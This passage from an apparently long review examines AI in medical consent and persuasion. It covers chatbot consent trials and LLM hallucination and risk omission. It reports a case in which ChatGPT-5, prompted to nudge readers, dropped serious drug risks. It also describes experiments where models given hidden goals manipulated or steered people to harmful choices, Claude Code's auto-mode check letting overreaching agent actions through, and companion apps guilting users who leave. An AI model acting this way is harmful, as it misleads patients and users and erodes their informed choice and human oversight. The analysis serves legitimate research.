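A consent chatbot can avoid that problem by presenting the whole form and taking questions along the way. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one called Rumi, built for an online survey about problematic social media use. Rumi presented the form section by section in the original wording, and twice asked whether people had questions. It chose its answers from a database of more than 200 questions and answers that the researchers wrote. They used GPT-3 only to suggest other wordings, which they checked by hand. This left little risk of invented answers, but Rumi could not answer roughly one question in seven.

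The researchers randomly assigned people to Rumi or to an ordinary online form, and 238 completed the study. Those who used Rumi got 61 percent of the comprehension questions right, compared with 46 percent for those who read the form. They also spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the consent process, compared with 1.24 minutes for the form group. The extra time may account for much of the gain, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of conversation. A fairer comparison would make people go through the form at Rumi's pace.

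Xiao and colleagues counted 449 questions from Rumi's 119 users. Nearly a fifth were small talk, and only about 71 concerned the risks of the study, so at least 48 people asked nothing about risks. The survey was not very dangerous, and Rumi had already told everyone the risks. But an assistant that mentioned risks only when asked would have left many users uninformed about them.

Rumi also increased people's trust that the researchers would handle their data properly. Its users rated that trust at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.9 for people who read the form, though the researchers had promised both groups the same thing. Rumi's users did not feel significantly more in control. If a friendly chatbot can raise trust without giving people any new reason for it, an operator who wants more people to agree has an incentive to make its chatbot friendly.

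Chatbots may put less social pressure on people than staff do. *RESPECT*, a paper on a conversational AI system for research consent, suggests that they might help people who defer to authority or want to look like model participants. This could reduce the kind of pressure Sommers and Bohns found, because people wouldn't have to refuse someone face to face. An earlier rule-based chatbot, which Schmidlen and colleagues tested in genetics, let people choose how much detail they got. Goldschmitt and colleagues report that users liked controlling the pace and depth of the explanation, but that doesn't mean they understood more than people who talked to a genetic counsellor.

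The trials so far compare as follows:

| Trial | People | AI system | Compared with | Result for comprehension | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin and colleagues | Patients having a first angiogram | Early ChatGPT | Usual consent | Better on risks | Equal satisfaction |
| Xiao and colleagues | 238 people joining an online survey | Mostly rule-based chatbot | Online form | 61% against 46% | More trust, six times as long |
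| Wood and colleagues | 125 urogynaecology patients | GPT-4o | Usual care | No difference in understanding of diagnosis | No difference in decisional conflict |
| Chung and colleagues | 18 vasectomy patients | ChatGPT | Visit alone | Doctors' impression only | Shorter visits |
| Gan and colleagues | 55 knee replacement patients | GPT-4, through a physician | Surgeon's explanation | Not tested | Less anxiety, more satisfaction |
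| Jayakumar and colleagues, first trial | 129 knee patients | Personal predictions | Education alone | Not reported | Better decision process |
| Jayakumar and colleagues, second trial | 201 knee patients | Personal predictions | Education alone | Not reported | Better decision process, less regret |

### Two reviews with different conclusions

Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic than Dababneh and colleagues. Their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, describes studies in which LLMs rewrote consent forms for surgery. The models often made the forms much easier to read. In one study, GPT-4 rewrote forms from 15 American academic medical centres and lowered their median reading level from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. But none of the studies of AI-written documents showed that patients understood more or made better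 decisions.

Both reviews can be right because they mostly concern different things. Koliou and colleagues' finding is about documents, which researchers usually gave to raters or scored with a formula. Such studies could not have shown better comprehension in patients, however good the documents were. Dababneh and colleagues' claim is about people who talked to a chatbot. The trial by Aydin and colleagues supports that claim, but a single trial is limited evidence.

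Koliou and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the direct evidence on surgical consent is limited to simulations and document analyses, because Chung's and Gan's trials studied real vasectomy and knee replacement patients. Including those trials would not have changed the conclusion about comprehension, since neither tested comprehension.

The reviews also contradict each other about a study by Decker and colleagues, who compared GPT-3.5's descriptions of six operations with surgeons' descriptions. According to Koliou and colleagues, GPT-3.5's were more complete and accurate. In Dababneh and colleagues' table, the surgeons scored higher, 2.2 against 1.6 out of 3, but the difference was not significant. The table's columns may be swapped. For another study, the table shows a lower score for the AI version, but the review's text reports a 15 percent improvement with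 AI.

Rewriting consent forms probably helps in some cases. Emanuel and colleagues' medium-length form raised comprehension without any AI, and an LLM could probably have produced something similar. But START's shorter form made no difference, so a better-written form doesn't guarantee that patients will understand more. A fair test of an AI tool would also compare it with conventional interactive tools, which is a harder comparison than usual care. Koliou and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 11 of 13 such tools improved comprehension.

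*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned trials in Dresden. Before a consultation, neurosurgery patients will receive a plain-language version of their medical documents, written by AI and then medically checked. The trials should help answer the question of comprehension, but may leave it partly open because they are mainly about how well doctors and patients communicate.

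### Mistakes and missing risks

*Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three main ways in which LLMs fail at consent: hallucination (presenting invented material as fact), omission, and bias between demographic groups. Studies of the older models found plenty of hallucination. Dababneh and colleagues report that when Kienzle and colleagues asked GPT-4 fifty questions about orthopaedic surgery, 37 percent of the 27 references it supplied did not exist. Most patients would not have discovered this, because they would not have looked up the references.

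Stroop and colleagues had spinal surgeons rate ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions. Of the surgeons, 97 percent found the answers very understandable, but 1.3 percent of the answers contained serious medical errors. If errors were independent, a patient who asked ten questions would have about a 12 percent chance of getting at least one serious error (1 − 0.987¹⁰). ChatGPT also covered only 48 percent of the content of the standard consent form, although it added some details that the form lacked.

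These results come from older models, and newer ones did better in some respects. In July 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues asked four chatbots for everything a patient would need to know before each of six cancer operations (*Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, 2025). All the sources that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cited for its answers were real. But ChatGPT wrongly implied that an operation on the lower stomach involved the oesophagus. xAI's Grok said that patients might be fed through a "rectal feeding tube" after surgery on the oesophagus, when the tube goes through the nose or into the small intestine.

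The scoring system Sidhu and colleagues used did not penalize such errors much, so an answer could score well and still contain false statements. Three surgeons rated each answer on 16 items, for a maximum of 80 points. Gemini averaged 72.3 and Grok 63.0. Gemini got 13 of its points from the three items about sources, while Grok got 2.7. Without those items, Grok would have scored slightly higher than Gemini, at about 60 points to 59, despite the error about the rectal feeding tube.

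Current models know far more than these, but some still guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

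These figures give wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, which makes about six wrong answers. Another that answers only 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest will give about two wrong answers and reply "I don't know" to the other 38. The second may be the better choice for consent, because a patient who hears "I don't know" can ask her surgeon. The test covers general knowledge, and an assistant working from the hospital's approved leaflet should need to guess less often.

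Patients have more trouble noticing omissions than errors, and in several of the studies the omissions concerned risks. In a study that Dababneh and colleagues include, Patil and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and Google's Bard left out information on adverse events when answering questions about eye conditions. Shao and colleagues judged 92 percent of ChatGPT's answers about chest surgery adequate, but found that it fell short on subjects including surgical complications. In a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery, which Koliou and colleagues describe, an LLM shortened the sentences and improved two readability scores, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower than the originals.

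Simplifying a text doesn't always lower its quality. When Abou-Abdallah and colleagues had GPT-3.5 simplify its answers about ear, nose and throat surgery, the answers' quality score fell by about 12 percent. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 simplify its answers about urology from a twelfth-grade to a seventh-grade reading level, and the quality stayed high. GPT-4 is the better model, which may explain the difference, but the subjects and the scoring also differed.

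### A text written to recruit

An LLM may also leave out risks because of its instructions. Rudra, Balke and colleagues showed how this could happen with ChatGPT-5, in a case study that TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026) summarizes. They asked it for three consent texts for a cancer trial in which people would take a new drug for the first time: a standard one, a strictly neutral one, and one that subtly nudged the reader towards joining.

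The nudged text emphasized close monitoring by doctors, the reversibility of side effects, and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two texts disclosed, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The university's summary says the results show how much can change "without changing a single fact". Every sentence in the nudged text may have been true, but someone who read only that text would not have learned that the drug could cause serious bleeding.

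The case study covers one trial and no participants, so it can't show how often an instruction like this would remove a risk or how many more people would join. It also gives no evidence that ChatGPT-5 favours recruitment by default, since the standard text included both risks. The study matters because a trial sponsor could add such an instruction in a single sentence, and patients would see only a warm, readable explanation. An ethics board that reviewed sample answers could miss the change unless it also checked them against the list of known risks, and a satisfaction survey would probably not reveal it either.

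### Comprehension questions written by AI

LLMs could also help test whether people understood an explanation. General questionnaires such as the QuIC don't cover the details of a particular trial, and writing a new quiz for every consent form takes time. In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials* (Gao, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 1,335 usable multiple-choice questions for 91 cancer trials. It was given 15 example questions that an oncologist had written for another trial, on subjects such as its purpose, risks, costs and alternatives.

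The researchers then had 504 people, some with clinical training, answer the questions with the consent forms in front of them. On average, about five people answered each question. In 97.9 percent of cases, the most popular answer was the one GPT-4 had marked as correct. This shows that readers could find the answers to most of the questions in the form, but not that people who answer correctly understand the trial. Some of the questions may also have been very easy, since one of the oncologist's own examples was a true-or-false question about whether the study involved research.

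Gao and colleagues examined by hand the 78 questions that had caused the most disagreement. In 27 cases the readers had made a mistake. In 17 GPT-4 had written a faulty question. Ten of these had more than one right answer, and seven had the wrong answer marked as correct. If a hospital required a correct answer to one of those seven before accepting consent, it would turn away patients who had understood and let through some who had not. Since the researchers looked only at disputed questions, they may have missed faulty ones that most readers answered the way GPT-4 did.

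Another 18 of the disputed questions asked about something that the consent form did not clearly cover. GPT-4 wrote them anyway because it was instructed to write a question on each subject. Such questions are a defect in a quiz, but they could be useful to an ethics board, because a question that nobody can answer from the form may reveal information the form should include. Four other LLMs disagreed with GPT-4's answer on most of the questions with wrong answers, missing information or ambiguous terms, so a second model could pick out many of the bad questions for a person to fix.

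The same team also ran a less rigorous test of AI-written summaries with patients. Eleven of 13 patients said that a summary had improved their understanding of a study they were joining, but the team did not test whether they knew more after reading it. An oncologist had corrected the summary beforehand, and the patients had just been through the normal consent discussion.

Chatbots don't reliably check comprehension on their own. Only one of the 24 answers that Sidhu and colleagues collected included an offer to help the user understand something, in that case a pathology report. The researchers had prompted the chatbots for all the information needed to consent, and the chatbots supplied it at length. An operator who wants teach-back would have to build it in.

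### Whether people accept consent taken by an AI

People seem willing to accept a consent conversation with an AI as valid, but they are less satisfied with it than with one led by a doctor. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomized British study in which people judged an imaginary consent conversation. When the researchers presented it as AI-supported, 87.6 percent judged the consent valid, but only 59.5 percent were satisfied. Satisfaction was above 93 percent when they attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or a surgeon.

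Since the exchange was the same, clearer or more complete information can't explain the gap of more than 33 percentage points. Some people may prefer to discuss surgery with a human. Others may have thought about who would be responsible for a mistake, which is a good reason to want a doctor involved.

Teasdale and colleagues had laypeople and medical staff spend 15 to 20 minutes discussing an operation with GPT-4 in a simulated consultation. Of the participants, 86 percent found the information clear and 71 percent felt sufficiently informed. Only 57 percent felt respected or would recommend the process, and 42 percent felt reassured about the security of their data.

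A favourable opinion of an AI explanation is also weak evidence that it was easy to follow. In a study by Trapp and colleagues that Dababneh and colleagues include, 94 percent of patients said that GPT-4's answers about radiotherapy were easy to understand, but the answers were at university graduate level by the readability formula the researchers used. Either the formula was too strict or the patients were overconfident, and a few comprehension questions would have shown which.

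The British figure of 87.6 percent doesn't show whether consent taken by an AI is valid. The people surveyed may have understood consent as disclosure, as most American physicians did in 1982, and judged it valid because the AI had stated the facts. They were also responding to an imagined conversation, and the students in Sommers and Bohns's experiments were bad at predicting how free they would feel to refuse. A more useful survey question would be whether a patient's consent is still valid if the AI left out a one percent risk of paralysis.

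## Experiments on how far AI can change decisions

Researchers set up most of the chatbots in those consent studies to explain a decision. In four other sets of experiments, researchers told LLMs to change people's minds and measured how far they succeeded. The results show how much an operator might gain by building an assistant that tries to persuade people to say yes. They don't show how a patient facing surgery would respond, because the experiments covered politics, donations, money, minor health choices and personal problems.

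### What makes a model persuasive

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 LLMs. The researchers told the model to persuade each person of one of 707 positions on British politics, from both left and right. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, agreement ended up an average of 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no such conversation.

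A shift of 9.4 points can change the decisions of more or fewer than 9.4 percent of people, depending on how many started near the line between yes and no. Suppose the ratings of 100 people run evenly from 0 to 100, everyone above 50 would say yes, and a conversation moves each person 10 points toward the AI's side. An AI arguing for the proposal would raise the number of yeses from 50 to 60, and one arguing against it would lower the number to 40. The decisions of 20 people would therefore depend on which side the AI took. That is far fewer than the 80 in the earlier invented example about surgery, but still enough to matter to a hospital's patients. If everyone had started near 10 or near 90, the same shift would have changed nobody's decision.

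Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Bigger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could add more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart, and that were thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

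Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training. They used 56,283 conversations whose effects they had measured to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points on average to two openly available models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A company with thousands of consent transcripts, each ending in a yes or a no, already has the data for a similar system and wouldn't need a leading model to run it.

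Personalization raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave some models the person's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party affiliation. Tailoring may therefore help the sales robot that Berzuk and colleagues imagined, which analyzes a customer's face and history, less than they feared. But a hospital's assistant could have information about a patient's pain and worries, which may be more useful for persuading her about surgery than age is for persuading someone about taxes.

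The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies at random, and giving people a lot of information worked best. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences, did worse than that basic instruction, although political campaigners admire both techniques. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but strategies that produce more claims may also differ in other ways.

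Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Over the whole study, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use information, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate. A typical person in those conditions therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

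The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the study with several universities. Its *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may make false claims because it has to keep producing facts, runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material. The established facts about one spinal operation are limited, so an assistant told to keep arguing for it might run out of them quickly.

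### Against debaters and canvassers

A second project, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

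| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching software let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any stage. They improved by only one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

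The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write shorter messages and respond more slowly. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's had 294 words and appeared in less than a second. When the AI had to write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about 92 seconds before each one, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

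The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of words did. But because length and delay changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The number of claims also probably doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, to about five per conversation, but they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12.

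Hackenburg and colleagues mention three ways a large number of claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Their data fit all three, but the differences are important for consent. The spinal patient might agree because the nineteenth fact concerns the job she wants to keep, which gives her a reason of her own. She might instead agree because she assumes nobody could list so many facts in favour of a bad operation, in which case she has hardly used the facts themselves.

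In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p, roughly three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead was at least 11p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave, gave more.

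Most of the effects had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment got another £1 to share, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced how much they gave.

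### Manipulation with and without instructions

Supplying information was the most effective strategy in these experiments, although much of the information was wrong. Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulation more directly, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. One group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative cues. For a second group, the researchers gave the model the same kind of goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

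Some participants considered a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and some chose between two fictitious food supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects. They could then act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only a goal. The researchers counted eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. They counted the cues with another LLM and checked its counts against human judgements only for policy conversations, so they gave no rates for finance or health.

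The version of the model told to manipulate used more than three times as many manipulative cues as the other version, but this made little difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, with no reliable difference between the two versions. Both also beat the cards in finance, where people were more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. In finance, the version told to manipulate did better than the other on one measure, strengthening a view that people already leaned towards.

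The health results were weaker, and one was in the opposite direction. People who talked to the version given only a goal were less likely than those who read the cards to become firmer in a preference they already had. The version told to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did. Neither version had a significant effect on whether people paid for a trial or asked to see an adviser.

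The model was compared with persuasive cards, which in the health domain looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that people resist AI when their health is involved, but it suggests that a hospital wouldn't always get more agreement from a chatbot than from a slanted leaflet.

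People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings, such as the information they relied on. These correlations are exploratory. The model may have used fear or guilt more with people who were already resisting, in which case these appeals would not have caused the failure to persuade.

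### Steering people to a worse choice

When a model changes someone's view of a policy, researchers can't easily say whether the person is better or worse off. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by writing situations with one good option and three harmful ones. Each of their 233 participants considered three imagined situations, either purchases, including a weight-loss medication, or personal troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist, one that cost more than the buyer's budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it expensive later.

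Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The manipulative version earned 100 points for moving the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. The third version had the same incentives and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

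| | Neutral version | Manipulative version | Manipulative version with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to the best purchase | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved to a harmful response to a personal trouble | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the best response to a personal trouble | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The purchase figures in the first row come from the paper's results section, but its abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral version and 62.3 percent for the manipulative one. In both sets of figures, the manipulative version led to a harmful purchase more often, by 26 to 33 percentage points.

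The manipulative versions often persuaded people to choose options that the researchers had designed to be worse. This counts against one defence of persuasive AI, that people follow a skilled advocate only when the reasons are good. However, the participants had nothing to lose, and the products had no brand names or real reviews to look up. Some of the problems may also have been hard, since even the neutral version's users moved to a harmful purchase more than a quarter of the time.

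The list of strategies added little, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But their manipulative version also had the participant's personality profile and instructions to consider that person's vulnerabilities before replying. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is better evidence that a goal can be enough, because the second version of their model was instructed not to deceive and still changed people's minds about policy and investments.

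In the purchase problems, 87 percent of people who talked to the simpler manipulative version found it helpful, as did 79 percent of those who talked to the one with strategies and 98 percent of those who talked to the neutral version. Only 13 percent of users of the simpler manipulative version and 29 percent of users of the one with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them about it directly. For the personal troubles, fewer than 10 percent did. An operator who asked users whether the assistant was helpful would therefore have learned very little about whether it had steered them.

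### Changed minds and better understanding

A consent assistant could use the most successful approach in these experiments, giving the spinal patient fact after fact about the operation, without appearing to trick her. An ethics board reading the transcript might take this for unusually thorough disclosure. Five replies of the AI's usual length total about 1,470 words, more than the entire short consent form that Emanuel and colleagues tested. If the facts are accurate and fairly chosen, the patient may end up better informed than she would be after a hurried talk with her surgeon, but facts that all favour surgery may only make her more willing to have it.

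The experiments can't distinguish these cases, because they mainly measured ratings and choices. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they felt they had learned. Slowing the AI down reduced this feeling by almost 12 points out of 100, so getting a lot of information quickly does make people feel better informed. But inaccurate claims were associated with feeling this way as strongly as accurate claims were. People were also almost unable to notice when the AI was making things up. The correlation between the share of its claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied was 0.05.

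Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues reporting that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. That result is about knowledge, but an operator also needs to know whether the same conversation pushed people towards an answer.

Some of the consent studies without AI, including those by Christopher and colleagues and by Emanuel and colleagues, measured both understanding and willingness to join. Experiments on persuasive AI could also measure both understanding and choice. A hospital could ask volunteers to imagine needing the spinal operation and randomly assign each of them an assistant that argues for surgery, one that argues against it, or one that only answers questions. All the volunteers would take the same test of understanding before deciding.

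Suppose 60 percent agreed after the first assistant and 40 percent after the second, with equal total test scores. Knowledge could still explain the difference, because one group might have learned the benefits and the other the risks. The test would therefore need separate scores for benefits, risks and alternatives. If the two groups matched on all three and still decided differently, the hospital would have good evidence that the assistants had changed decisions through something other than the facts on the test, such as emphasis or persistence.

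People may also push back less against an AI's claims than against a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to persuade it.

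A patient tests what she hears partly by objecting, and her objections also reveal what she has misunderstood. If she is less inclined to challenge a chatbot than a surgeon, her mistakes may stay hidden, even if she finds the chatbot easier to refuse. But exercise times are a trivial subject, and a patient with a lot at stake may well argue.

### Whether the effects appear outside the laboratory

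Several writers accept these findings but doubt that they matter much in ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that getting people's attention and changing views they already hold are both harder than persuading them. In the experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics, which hardly anyone does unprompted.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave sceptics of AI persuasion some evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this, lost badly, and did worse than the polls had predicted. Some campaigns also had chatbots text with voters. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those kept talking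 for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

The election result alone is weak evidence, because many other things influenced voters and an advertisement is not a conversation. The reply rate is more informative, and suggests that the chatbots failed mainly because most voters never talked to them. It doesn't show how much the chatbots influenced the few who did. Tadepalli similarly argues that people in experiments volunteer their attention and may not hold their opinions very strongly.

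In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) is sceptical for broader reasons. Linch counts building relationships, spreading ideas and holding people's attention as parts of persuasion, and guesses that by that standard current AI is between an average person and an average professional. Linch also thinks the donation result sounds more impressive than it is, because people were giving away fractions of a pound. Someone might give 50p to end a conversation pleasantly but still refuse to set up a monthly payment.

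Linch also describes contrary evidence. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts reached about the 98th percentile for changing minds, compared with the forum's human users. The same model, GPT-4o, had reached about the 78th when paid raters judged its arguments for OpenAI. The two measures are different, and the Reddit accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. But the AI seems to have done very well on a real forum, where people had asked for arguments and were already paying attention.

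### A conversation the patient can't skip

The spinal patient is in a similar position to those forum users. She can't have the operation without going through the consent process, and she has good reason to read what the hospital's assistant writes. The sceptics' main argument, that persuasive AI struggles to get an audience, is therefore weak for consent to surgery or a clinical trial. It is stronger for software terms, which few people read for long enough to follow an argument. But nearly everyone accepts those terms anyway, so the company behind the homework app has little need to persuade anyone.

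Simon's other point, that views are hard to shift once people hold them, also applies less to her. Most adults have had opinions about taxes or immigration for years, while a patient may have first heard of her operation last week. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest and concerns AI's lead over humans, not its total effect, but it gives no reason to expect inexperienced patients to be harder to persuade.

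Other differences may protect her. She has far more to lose than a £1 bonus, so she may check claims that a paid participant would let pass. She can also talk to her surgeon and her family, whereas the people in the experiments heard from one stranger at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener knows and trusts, such as doctors who message their patients. But patients who trust their surgeon may extend that trust to an assistant the hospital provides.

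The effects of AI persuasion fade, but this is less reassuring for a patient than for a voter. A political campaign needs a change of mind to last until election day, while a hospital needs it to last only until the patient signs. If she signs at the end of the chat, she consents when the assistant's influence is probably strongest, and she can't withdraw that consent after the operation. A wait before signing might help, though the follow-ups don't show how long it would have to be. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

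## How deployed AI systems ask for and influence decisions

Some AI agents ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on its user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, gave the figure as 97 percent.

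### When nearly everyone approves

A 97 percent approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were good, or that hardly anyone read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and a careful user would refuse 30 of them and approve 970. A user who refuses 3 percent at random, without reading any, would also approve about 970 but stop only about one of the 30 bad requests.

Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were bad. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the decline suggests that frequent asking makes each approval less meaningful.

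Users are more critical of some requests than others. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they see far fewer plans than commands. The flight-booking agent's request to pay for one ticket is probably more like a plan than a command, so the 97 percent figure may not apply to it.

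Some of the approval may also reflect trust. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from checking every action to watching the work as a whole.

Anthropic responded by asking users less often. In March 2026 it released a preview of "auto mode", in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

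The check has to determine what the user has already permitted, which applies Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between broad and narrow permission. Anthropic tried the March version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the check let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

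### Companion apps when users try to leave

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving. The study collected 200 replies per app, and two people classified each one.

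In the five commercial apps, 37.4 percent of 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. The abstract gives 43 percent, which doesn't match the counts for the individual apps. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent at Chai to 59 percent at PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Another 13 percent described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

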